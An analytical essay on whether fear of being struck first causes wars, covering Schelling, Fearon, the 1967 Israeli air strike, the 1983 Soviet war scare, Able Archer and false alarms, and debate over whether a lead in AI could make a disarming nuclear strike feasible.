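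Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever ruled out every possible settlement. European leaders had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914, and they began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis. He thinks the advantage they saw in striking first narrowed the range of possible settlements, so that a few costly moves were enough to commit both sides to war. On this account, weapons contributed to the war even if it resulted from political choices.

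In the model, the range of settlements can disappear only if striking first improves a state's chance of winning. If striking first merely reduces the attacker's losses, the range narrows but never disappears. A nuclear strike that left the victim able to retaliate would mostly have this weaker effect, and both sides would still suffer enormous losses. The danger is much greater if a government believes it can carry out a disarming strike.

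Fearon is also sceptical of reciprocal fear. He thinks two governments should be able to reassure each other by talking if neither would attack a peaceful rival. Later economic models of fear under uncertainty weaken this objection, as do false alarms, which governments cannot prevent by making promises.

### Protecting allies, and Schelling's advice on Berlin

A government may have good reasons to accept less crisis stability. Gavin argues that the United States could have deterred an attack on its own territory fairly easily, but it had also promised to defend Western Europe against stronger Soviet conventional forces. In a 1985 interview, Wohlstetter said the American strategic force "was not designed to deter an attack on the United States". Its purpose was to deter or fight a war in Europe.

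That meant threatening to use nuclear weapons first, which is hard to believe of a government that expects to lose its cities if it does. West German leaders wanted assurance that the United States would carry out the threat, and would hit targets to the east rather than on German soil. Providing that assurance required plans for early counterforce strikes. Without it, West Germany might have built its own bomb, which could have led to war with the Soviet Union. Accepting mutual vulnerability might therefore have made Europe more dangerous.

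West Berlin, a hundred miles inside East Germany, was the hardest place to defend. In *Report by Dean Acheson*, the former secretary of state told the Kennedy administration in 1961 that the city's ultimate protection was Soviet fear of a war that would eventually become nuclear. He reasoned that if Khrushchev now meant to interfere with the city, that fear must have weakened.

President Kennedy read a memorandum by Schelling on the same problem over the weekend of 21 July 1961. Schelling assumed that Soviet leaders would not believe an early threat of all-out nuclear attack, and he saw little use in firing nuclear weapons to win a battle around Berlin. He argued that the United States should plan instead for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". A few nuclear explosions, possibly on Soviet territory, would show that the risk of general war was rising, and destroying the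 targets would be incidental. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, noted that the memorandum had made a "deep impression" on the president.

This is hard to reconcile with Schelling's work on surprise attack. In an essay on arms control that the journal *Daedalus* later reprinted, Schelling (2005) recommended "military collaboration with potential enemies to reduce the likelihood of war". The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Gavin quotes, also noticed that Schelling wanted to reassure the enemy when he wrote about arms control, but when he wrote about deterrence he wanted to convince the enemy that his side would not back down.

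Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official during the crisis, later explained his objection to the memorandum: "If 3 used, they might use 6; then you hit them with 12." Sooner or later, he said, somebody would decide to use the advantages of a first strike. But his objection depends on a first strike having advantages, as it did in 1961. On 5 September Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, sent Kennedy's military representative a paper on a limited first strike. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, has obtained a copy.

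If both sides had secure forces, Schelling's bargaining with nuclear explosions would still be appalling, but neither side would gain much by escalating to an all-out attack. His two recommendations are therefore less contradictory than Gavin suggests. They still conflict somewhat, because the threat works partly by making the enemy fear that events will get out of control, and secure forces make that less likely.

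Gavin is right that no president could treat stability with the Soviet Union as the only aim. The same problem exists today. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Optimal Deterrence* reports that some American allies have begun to discuss openly whether to acquire nuclear weapons. It also warns that expanding US nuclear forces to reassure them could speed up an arms race.

### The stability-instability paradox

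In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described another drawback of secure retaliation. If each side is confident that the other will avoid nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight smaller wars. This idea, known as the stability-instability paradox, implies that crisis stability could lead to more crises.

The overall danger depends on how many crises there are and how likely each is to end in nuclear war. Suppose two states with vulnerable forces have two crises in a decade, each with a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war, for a total risk of about 6 per cent. If secure forces led to six crises but cut the chance in each to 0.5 per cent, the total would fall to about 3 per cent. If the chance in each fell only to 2 per cent, the total would rise to about 11 per cent. The paradox is therefore a reason to worry about small wars even when forces are secure, but it doesn't show that vulnerable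 forces would be safer.

Bernard Brodie, a colleague of Schelling's, thought in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* that Soviet behaviour over Berlin in 1948–49, 1958 and 1961 showed a reluctance to push too hard. In Cuba, Moscow backed down quickly when the United States stood firm. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons during the Berlin blockade and much weaker forces than the United States in the later crises. Its caution in those crises is a poor guide to how it would behave once it could count on being able to retaliate.

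### Would an ability to limit damage deter better?

Advocates of damage limitation want the United States to be able to destroy enough enemy weapons, before or after launch, to survive a nuclear war in tolerable condition. In *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities* (1978), Carl Builder of RAND argued that this ability would deter conflict rather than encourage nuclear war. He wanted counterforce weapons for a credible first strike as well as for retaliation. He thought the United States needed them more than the Soviet Union did because of lasting differences in their vital interests and conventional forces. On this reasoning, a Soviet leader would be less likely to invade West Germany if he thought the United States could answer with a first strike and survive.

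Gray gave a reason to doubt that American restraint would bring Soviet restraint. He argued that Soviet doctrine aimed at "assured survival" in a nuclear war, and that the Soviets were deploying weapons that undermined the Western idea of stability. The Heritage Foundation (2026) applies similar reasoning to missile defence. It argues that an adversary should be less willing to start even a conventional war if he thinks the United States can blunt his attack and he cannot blunt American retaliation.

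These arguments are most convincing about the period before a crisis. Once a crisis has begun, the same forces give the adversary a reason to act early. Ellsberg's critical risk was about 93 per cent for a government that valued striking first at −0.4 and being struck at −0.5. Suppose that better American counterforce weapons lowered the value of being struck to −1.4, because Soviet leaders would lose their weapons and with them any means of bargaining. Their critical risk would fall to 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or about 58 per cent. The American weapons would also give them more reason to expect an attack, as would the exposed missiles that Ellsberg opposed.

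The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a research group that favours targeting military forces, disputes that such targeting gives opponents an incentive to strike first. A state with vulnerable weapons has much to lose from escalating, but it may expect to lose those weapons anyway. Like Acton, the Council on Foreign Relations thinks such a state might then use a few of them or disperse its forces without launching an all-out attack.

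Damage limitation also has to work extremely well. Destroying 99 per cent of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads would still leave about 18. Dallas Boyd notes that American leaders describe a single act of nuclear terrorism as intolerable, yet maintain forces for preemptive strikes that could bring far worse retaliation. The argument is stronger against a state with a small arsenal, but even there it holds only if the crises that damage limitation prevents outweigh the danger it adds to those that still occur.

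### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

If politics explains nearly everything, making weapons more or less vulnerable should have little effect on the danger of war while a dispute stays the same. Records of crisis meetings should show leaders arguing about what is at stake and paying little attention to who might fire first. The danger should fade once they settle the dispute, even if their missiles are still exposed. The 1963 bargain over Berlin fits this last prediction well, since it calmed Europe while Soviet forces were still much weaker than American ones.

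If vulnerability adds a danger of its own, the same two rivals in the same dispute should go on alert earlier and react to weaker warnings when their weapons are exposed, and their leaders should cite the fear of being struck as a reason to act at once. If Fearon is right, these effects should be small in calm years and largest in a crisis over something hard to divide. The American planning of September 1961 supports this combined view. Officials considered a first strike because of Berlin, and it looked feasible because Soviet forces were exposed. But they wanted an advantage in a war they might have to fight, so the episode is weaker evidence for reciprocal fear.

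A clean test would require a case in which vulnerability changed but the dispute did not, and in the Cold War both often changed together. A single case can also mislead. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that the conditions he identified are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that the outcome depends partly on chance. If so, explaining why one crisis ended in war is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A pattern across many crises, including those in which leaders feared an attack but held back, would be better evidence.

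## Has fear of being struck first started wars?

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Only three qualified: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Even in these he found other strong motives.

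Reiter's main explanation is that striking first hurts a government politically. The attacker usually takes the blame for the war, and it may lose foreign support that it needs more than it needs surprise. Moral objections may also restrain leaders. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper the Pentagon has released, suggests that a strong American aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its early nuclear monopoly.

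Three wars in 67 is about 4 per cent, but this figure doesn't measure how likely a crisis between vulnerable forces is to end in a preemptive attack. In most of those 67 wars, neither side could have quickly crippled the other by striking first. Estimating that likelihood would require counting the crises in which striking first offered a large advantage, including those that ended peacefully. Reiter's definition also excludes wars in which a first-strike advantage mattered but wasn't the main cause. Fearon describes one way it can matter, by narrowing the range of possible settlements.

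China's intervention in Korea, one of the three cases, fits Schelling's mechanism poorly. Chinese leaders sent troops as American-led forces approached their border, partly because they expected the United States to threaten China next. But the American commanders were not advancing out of fear that China would attack them, and China had no vulnerable force that it had to use before losing it. The war of June 1967 comes much closer to Schelling's example of the two armed men on the stairs.

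### June 1967

In mid-May 1967 Soviet officials told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops against Syria. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved his army into the Sinai desert and told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave. On 22 May he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran, Israel's southern sea route, to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves, and on 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt.

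Both air forces were vulnerable to a surprise attack. Egypt parked its roughly 420 combat aircraft in the open. Israel had about 200, crowded onto a few airfields within minutes' flight of Egyptian bases in Sinai. Whichever side attacked first could expect to catch many of the other's aircraft on the ground and then bomb the other's army freely. Israeli pilots had rehearsed such an attack for years.

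Each government considered attacking first. The Egyptian high command had a plan to attack in late May, but Nasser called it off after the Soviet Union warned him against starting a war. According to later Egyptian accounts, he told his commanders on 2 June to expect an Israeli attack within days and said that Egypt would accept the first strike, because if it attacked first it would lose international support and might bring the United States into the war. His air force commander objected, but expected an Israeli first strike to destroy only about a fifth of his aircraft.

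Israel's generals pressed for an early attack. President Lyndon Johnson told the Israeli foreign minister on 26 May that American intelligence saw no sign of an imminent Egyptian attack and expected Israel to win in any case. Two days later the Israeli cabinet split nine to nine and decided to give diplomacy more time. Moshe Dayan, who favoured war, became defence minister on 1 June. On 4 June the cabinet concluded that the Arab armies were deployed for an attack that threatened the country's existence, and it authorised a strike.

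Israeli aircraft reached the Egyptian airfields on the morning of 5 June, after the dawn patrols had landed. Israel kept only 12 fighters at home. The first wave broke up the runways, and the attackers then destroyed the stranded aircraft. By the end of the day Egypt had lost about 300 aircraft, nearly all on the ground. Israel also attacked the Jordanian and Syrian air forces that day and lost 19 aircraft. The Egyptian commander had badly underestimated what a first strike could do, which helps explain why Nasser was willing to wait for one.

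The role of fear in the Israeli decision is harder to judge. Israel had declared since 1957 that it would treat the closing of the straits as grounds for war. It could not keep its reservists away from their jobs for long without badly damaging its economy. Some generals wanted to destroy the Egyptian army while it was within reach, and others feared that doing nothing would encourage further challenges. Menachem Begin, who sat in the cabinet that June, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him.

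Along with the fear of attack, the blockade and the mobilisation made waiting less attractive. In Wohlstetter's comparison of risks, a government in that position needs less suspicion of an attack to justify striking first. Israel might well have gone to war over the straits even if it had been certain that Egypt would not attack. The exposed aircraft explain the timing and form of the attack, and the generals' impatience with every day of diplomacy, better than they explain the decision to go to war.

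Six years later, Israel again considered striking first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders knew that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to bomb Syria before it could attack. The prime minister, Golda Meir, refused even though she was sure an attack was coming, mainly because she thought Israel would need American help and would not get it if it appeared to have started the war.

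Meir's decision supports Reiter's point about the political damage from striking first. But since 1967 Egypt had also put its aircraft in concrete shelters and built up its missile defences, so Israel had much less to gain from a first strike. Egypt's forces had become less vulnerable while the dispute over territory and recognition continued, so comparing the two crises comes close to a test that the Cold War never provided. However, Israel had also become more dependent on the United States, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered more.

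### What the Soviet Union feared in the early 1980s

No state has launched a preemptive nuclear attack, so the nuclear evidence consists of occasions when one might have happened. The most disputed is the "war scare" of 1981 to 1984, when Soviet officials spoke openly of the danger of war. Relations had worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Reagan was rebuilding American forces, and NATO planned to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983.

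The Soviet Union had over 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons by the late 1970s but was poorly prepared for a surprise attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for President George H. W. Bush, estimated that Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles and 5 to 15 minutes' warning of submarine-launched ones. Most of the forces needed several days to reach full readiness. By 1983, new radars and satellites had raised the warning of a land-based attack to about 30 minutes. By Soviet calculations, the Pershing IIs then cut it to about 8 minutes for an attack on Moscow. The missile could not actually reach the city from its planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources overstated its range by 700 kilometres.

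In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to collect signs that the United States was preparing one. The fear behind it was probably genuine rather than propaganda, according to a study published by the CIA (1997). In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts a list of things to watch for. The signs considered for the programme included unusually full car parks at the White House, blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock, transfers of large assets to Swiss banks and removal of treasures from museums.

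According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, RYAN also had a computer model that scored Soviet strength against an American baseline of 100, because its designers thought decisive superiority might tempt the United States to strike. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the model held 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, and that by 1984 it put Soviet power at only 45 per cent of American power. The 1990 review said the model was meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a preemptive attack might be justified.

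Watching car parks and blood drives might have shown that an attack was coming within days. A falling score for national strength gave a reason to worry about the coming years, which is closer to the motive for a preventive attack. A government would have been wrong to treat the score as evidence of an imminent strike.

Collecting signs of an attack also tended to increase the alarm that had prompted the collection. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that KGB posts had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. He thought that some of the London post's reports in the summer of 1983 might have increased the alarm in Moscow. In Schelling's warning model, a frightened government makes its warning system more sensitive and so gets more false alarms. RYAN was also flawed because headquarters told its observers what it expected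 them to find.

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that none of this could have brought the Soviet Union close to war in 1983, because RYAN barely worked. East German and Czechoslovak files show that it was a research project run by a KGB institute, whose staff were still arguing about which warning signs to include and settled on a final list of 292 only in 1986. A month before the supposed crisis, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German allies that the central decisions about the project had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, considered it a waste of time.

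### Able Archer

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the 1983 script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO fired a few nuclear weapons as a warning before launching an all-out attack. That year's exercise followed months of much larger manoeuvres. The White House kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to avoid alarming Moscow.

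Some features were new that year. According to a British report of March 1984 quoted by the National Security Archive, NATO had substantially changed its message formats, and the forces had gone through each stage of alert on paper instead of beginning at full alert, as in earlier years. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

The Soviet air force reacted. The fullest account is a 1989 memorandum by Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe at the time of the events. It appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, part of an appendix that the department has since deleted from its official history. On 5 November Perroots read an intercept report saying that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it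 ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied throughout East Germany, it covered at least 108 aircraft.

Perroots's commander asked him whether American forces should raise their own alert. Perroots said the evidence was too thin. He did not see a second report, that another Soviet air army had gone on alert and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, until December. He later wrote that he did not know what he would have advised if he had seen both reports in November.

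Perroots's decision matters for Schelling's argument because an American alert would have given the Soviet side real evidence of preparations for war. Gordievsky said that analysts in Moscow expected NATO to attack from a particular stage of alert, the one NATO was then rehearsing, so they could have mistaken an American precaution for confirmation of an attack. The Americans did nothing, and the Soviet aircraft returned to normal a few days later.

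### Two readings of the same alert

American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. Moscow had put only selected air units on alert, and the agencies reasoned that a government expecting a nuclear attack would have done more. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rejected this conclusion six years later, after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. It judged that the exercise had worried the Soviets, and that American actions might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

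Most of the review's evidence concerned military activity. Jones and colleagues list more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and a halt to nearly all other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. The Board's main complaint was that analysts had not set out each possible explanation and asked what would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Dismissing a real Soviet fear could lead the United States to hold provocative exercises, whereas taking a pretended fear seriously would do much less harm.

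This is good advice for a government that has to decide what to do, but it is not evidence that the fear was real. Miles disputes the evidence that it was. The claim that Able Archer nearly caused a war goes back largely to Gordievsky, who recalled an urgent KGB telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. No one has found the telegram. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence knew the script of the exercise and described it as routine, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported that the alliance was not preparing for war. Soviet officers also monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order.

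The behaviour of the Soviet leadership also supports Miles. A preemptive strike would have had to go through the Politburo, the ruling committee. It met on 15 and 24 November and dealt mostly with domestic business. It had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, so it did meet when its members saw serious danger. The general secretary, Yuri Andropov, was ill in bed, and his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits. Several senior officers and diplomats later said they had never feared an attack that month, and some had not heard of the exercise.

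Miles relies heavily on East European archives and on interviews given long afterwards, because most of the KGB's files are closed. Evidence about the Politburo also can't establish what the air force thought. According to the second report Perroots saw, the chief of the Soviet air forces ordered at least part of the alert himself. Miles describes such steps as a normal response to large NATO manoeuvres, and says that missile officers were told to be more alert because of the national holiday on 7 November. Neither explanation fully accounts for preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

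The dates of the exercise matter here, and they are disputed. The British report dated it to 2 to 11 November. A letter in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) rejects those dates based on a US Air Force report written at the time, and Miles gives 7 to 11 November. If he is right, the Soviet alert began five days before the exercise proper, perhaps in response to the preliminary messages or the earlier manoeuvres. Miles adds that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the script turned to nuclear weapons. Commanders who suspected that the exercise concealed an attack would hardly have relaxed then. The flying halt that Jones and colleagues describe lasted a day longer, which weakens the argument only slightly.

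The two accounts agree on more than their titles suggest. Miles accepts that Soviet leaders feared the combination of American missiles accurate enough to disarm them and defences that could stop any Soviet missiles that survived, and that they expected the balance to get worse. But he denies that they expected an attack in November 1983. A CIA report that the National Security Archive published in 2025 described Soviet doctrine as having "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale" and said that the Pershing IIs increased the incentive to strike first. The same report said that the agency did not know how far the war scare reflected a real fear of imminent war.

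The evidence indicates a lasting Soviet fear of vulnerability and real precautions by some air units. It does not show that anyone in Moscow with the power to order a preemptive strike considered doing so. The main danger was what might have happened if the Americans had answered the alert with one of their own.

### False alarms, 1979 to 1983

In Schelling's second model war comes from a government acting on a mistaken warning. Warning systems made several serious mistakes in these years.

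| Date | What the system reported | What had failed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack on the United States | Data from a simulated attack had entered the live American system | Radars and satellites showed no missiles |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles, up to 2,200 | A faulty computer chip inserted the digit 2 where there should have been zeros | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors showed nothing |
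| 26 September 1983 | American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Soviet satellites took sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames | The duty officer judged it a false alarm |

American forces began responding to the false alarms before officers ruled out an attack. In 1979 fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. In June 1980 bomber crews started their engines. In both years officers compared the warnings on their screens with raw data from separate sensors within minutes. The faults were in the computers that handled the warnings, so the sensors remained a reliable check.

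The Soviet alarm was harder to check because the sensor itself was wrong. Soviet ground radar could not have detected American missiles until later in their flight, so the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to rely on judgement. He later explained that the satellite system was new and he did not trust it. He also said that it showed only five missiles, when a real first strike would have used hundreds.

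Popular accounts often credit him alone with preventing a war. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, for instance, says that he broke protocol by not informing his superiors. But according to Miles, the General Staff learned of the officer's conclusion and accepted it immediately. If so, the Soviet Union had other protection against the error besides his judgment.

Miles takes the episode as further evidence that Soviet commanders did not expect an attack, because commanders who feared one would have challenged Petrov. But an officer could believe that the United States was planning a massive surprise attack and still doubt that it would begin with five missiles. The alarm also came weeks before Able Archer and the first Pershing deployments. The episode shows, reassuringly, that the General Staff would not act on weak evidence that night, but it is less useful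 for judging what the General Staff feared.

None of the three alarms came during an acute crisis. The officers were calm and had time to compare sensors, so their behavior is only partial evidence of how they would act if they expected war. A proper test of Schelling's model would be a fault like the one in 1979 during something like the Cuban missile crisis.

### What the absence of a nuclear war can show

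Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, had already argued that decisions, not accidents, cause wars, and that an accident leads to a decision for war only if the people in charge believe waiting is very dangerous. They need not believe this if their weapons would survive an attack. He suggested that keeping bombers in the air might cause more accidents but make accidental war less likely.

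On this reasoning, the false alarms ended safely partly because both superpowers had missiles at sea and could still retaliate if they waited a few minutes and the attack proved real. Someone who shares Gavin's view that politics matters more would reply that neither side had any reason to start a war at the time, and that sensible officers knew it. Both explanations predict that the alarms would end safely, so the outcome doesn't show which mattered more.

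The small number of nuclear crises makes it even harder to tell whether fear of being struck first could start a nuclear war. Suppose that there have been six crises in which this fear could have mattered, and that each carried a 5 per cent chance of a preemptive attack. The chance of getting through all six without one would be about 74 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if the fear could never start a nuclear war. The absence of a preemptive attack is therefore only slight evidence that it never could, even though a 5 per cent risk in each crisis would be a very serious danger.

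In the early 1960s, Soviet leaders had good reason to fear a disarming strike and did not attack first. This is a weak test of whether such fear starts wars, because they could not have destroyed more than a fraction of the American force and so had little to gain by attacking. Exposed weapons make a state fearful, but it is tempted to strike only if striking would save it from something worse. In 1961 only the United States had that option, and Kennedy did not use it. His restraint is some evidence that even a large military advantage may not be enough to make a state strike first, at least when it could still lose several cities if the plan went wrong.

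## Could AI make a disarming strike possible? The two main answers

In 1961 Soviet missiles were so few and so exposed that American officials could seriously study a plan to destroy them on the ground. Silos, submarines and mobile launchers have since made a disarming strike on Russia look nearly impossible. Some analysts think AI could reverse this, because a state with a large lead in AI might learn to find, hit and intercept its rival's weapons faster than the rival could protect them. Others think such a strike would still be too difficult and uncertain for any leader to order.

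### The case for worry

The worry is older than today's AI systems. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that new technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. The Belfer Center's summary of their research, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that the chance of one warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent by 2017. Better sensors were also making submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, and arms cuts since the Cold War had left attackers with fewer targets. Lieber and Press listed AI among several technologies that made these trends worse.

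Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives similar figures for land-based missiles. Two American warheads aimed at one Russian silo had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance now. Greater accuracy also lets an attacker aim a third warhead at the same silo, with less risk that one explosion will disable the next warhead. If a state had 300 such silos and each warhead hit or missed independently, about 63 silos would survive two warheads each at the 1985 odds, and about 12 at today's. A third warhead per silo would cut that to two or three, and the attack would then use 900 warheads, about half of those the United States has deployed.

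Accuracy also allows smaller warheads. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of its yield, so an attacker that halves its average miss distance can be as likely to destroy the silo with an eighth of the yield. Smaller warheads detonated in the air would cause little fallout and kill far fewer civilians, which might weaken a leader's moral objections to striking.

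*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives an economic reason to think a lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. An attacker has to prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles launched by the forces that survive, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks this has so far been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI that does most engineering work could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. If only one side had such AI, it could afford several large programmes at once, including satellites and underwater drones to track hidden weapons and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

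The argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an extra weapon with the price of countering it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which favours the missile's owner. The defence would have the advantage if the interceptor cost only $100,000, but that would be a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the interceptor's price equal to the missile's, before allowing for the extra interceptors needed because of decoys and misses.

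Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and about 21 per cent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching the product. If AI made everything else free, a tenfold saving would still require cutting these production and launch costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths, even though they include materials and technicians' work. Pimpale expects larger savings on military products, because security rules and paperwork add so much to their cost.

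In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he concludes that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible. Most bombers, mobile launchers and submarines are then at known bases, so the attacker has to find only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead could prepare such an attack in two to five years. It might then reveal the capability and demand concessions instead of attacking, though this would give its rival time to respond.

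Peacetime is also when a government has the least reason to strike first. In Wohlstetter's comparison of risks, a leader strikes first because waiting looks dangerous, and in quiet times it usually doesn't. Once a crisis makes waiting look dangerous, the other side can send its submarines to sea and move its missile trucks out of their garrisons. A disarming strike is therefore easiest when a leader has the least reason to attempt one, unless he wants dominance enough to start a nuclear war for it.

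### The case for doubt

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in an interview published in March 2026 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. An attacker could try to destroy all its rival's weapons, cut them off from launch orders, or stop them in flight. AI might help with each of these, but the attacker would have to deal with every submarine, truck and silo at nearly the same moment. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

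Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and that each outcome is independent of the others. Its chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or only about 60 per cent. If the chance against each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all ten is about 90 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

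In reality, some failures would probably be shared. One AI system might track all ten submarines, so a single flaw in it, or a single trick that fooled it, could save them all. If every failure had a shared cause, the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all ten, compared with 60 per cent if failures were independent, and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. A failed attack would then leave ten submarines able to retaliate, whereas with independent failures it would usually leave only one. A shared flaw is also harder to discover in advance. The attacker would notice ordinary misses while practising tracking submarines in peacetime, but would not encounter a decoy or jammer that the defender was saving for war.

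The same example shows why Pimpale's argument depends on missile defence. If the attacker could stop everything that one surviving submarine fired, its chance of escaping retaliation from the submarines would rise from 60 to 91 per cent when failures are independent. When failures are shared, the defence would not help, because either no submarines would survive or all ten would, and ten would overwhelm it.

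Defenders can also cheaply lower the odds of a successful strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, dummy launchers and trucks that drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI. Each decoy gives the attacker another target and makes every detection less certain. AI could also help design the deception. Press replies that AI is good at picking faint patterns out of noise and will improve as it trains on more data. He adds that even those who doubt AI's value to an attacker accept that the operators of nuclear forces will become less confident that their weapons would survive.

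Finally, the attacker could never fully test its plan. Israel could rehearse its 1967 air attack for years, but nobody can practise sinking every Russian submarine, and trying out malware on a real launch network might look like the start of a war. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on a claim that nobody had been able to check.

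This is the doubters' best argument, but it assumes that the president has a tolerable alternative. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor even though its planners disagreed over whether the chance of success was 60 or 40 per cent. A leader convinced that an attack was coming might accept odds that would be absurd in peacetime. He might also accept a first strike that left the enemy with some weapons if he thought he would lose two cities instead of twenty.

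### How quickly the defender could adapt

Both camps expect a threatened state to respond, so timing matters a great deal. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast other states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, the slower state is exposed for a period. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives a reason to fear this, noting that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Pimpale's attacker would need less than half that time.

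But a defender can build decoys within months and keep more of its existing submarines at sea, without waiting for a new one. The attacker also has a great deal to build, and its rival would see the satellites and interceptors going up. Pimpale concedes that people's ability to run experiments would eventually limit the pace of research, however capable the AI became.

A breakthrough in analysing data that the attacker already collects could come much faster, and Winter-Levy points out that other states might not know it had happened. It might reveal where most of the hidden weapons were, but the attacker would still need interceptors for the rest. The worried side's case is therefore stronger for a sudden gain in tracking than for a complete disarming capability, which needs large and visible construction.

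The answer may also depend on the rival. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear arsenal mostly gives its owner time to improve its protection. China has its own AI industry and could use that time well, so according to the essay, the United States would probably be unable to overcome China's deterrent. Russia has far more warheads but little ability to compete in AI, and smaller nuclear powers have neither advantage. Even so, the essay argues that destroying weapons alone would be unlikely to defeat nuclear deterrence.

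### Real and feared vulnerability

Governments act on what they believe, so even a mistaken belief that the strike would work can be dangerous. In Schelling's payoff game, each side prefers to attack once it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. If both sides come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that h is 0.8 instead of 0.5, this threshold falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

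A lead in AI would probably change the payoffs unevenly. Suppose a surprise attack by the leading state would be worth 0.8 to that state and mean a loss of 0.8 for its rival, while an attack by the rival would still be worth 0.5 to the rival and mean a loss of 0.5 for the leader. The leader's threshold falls from 50 to about 29 per cent because it has more to gain by striking. The rival's threshold also falls, to about 38 per cent, because it has more to lose by waiting, even though it can do no more damage than before.

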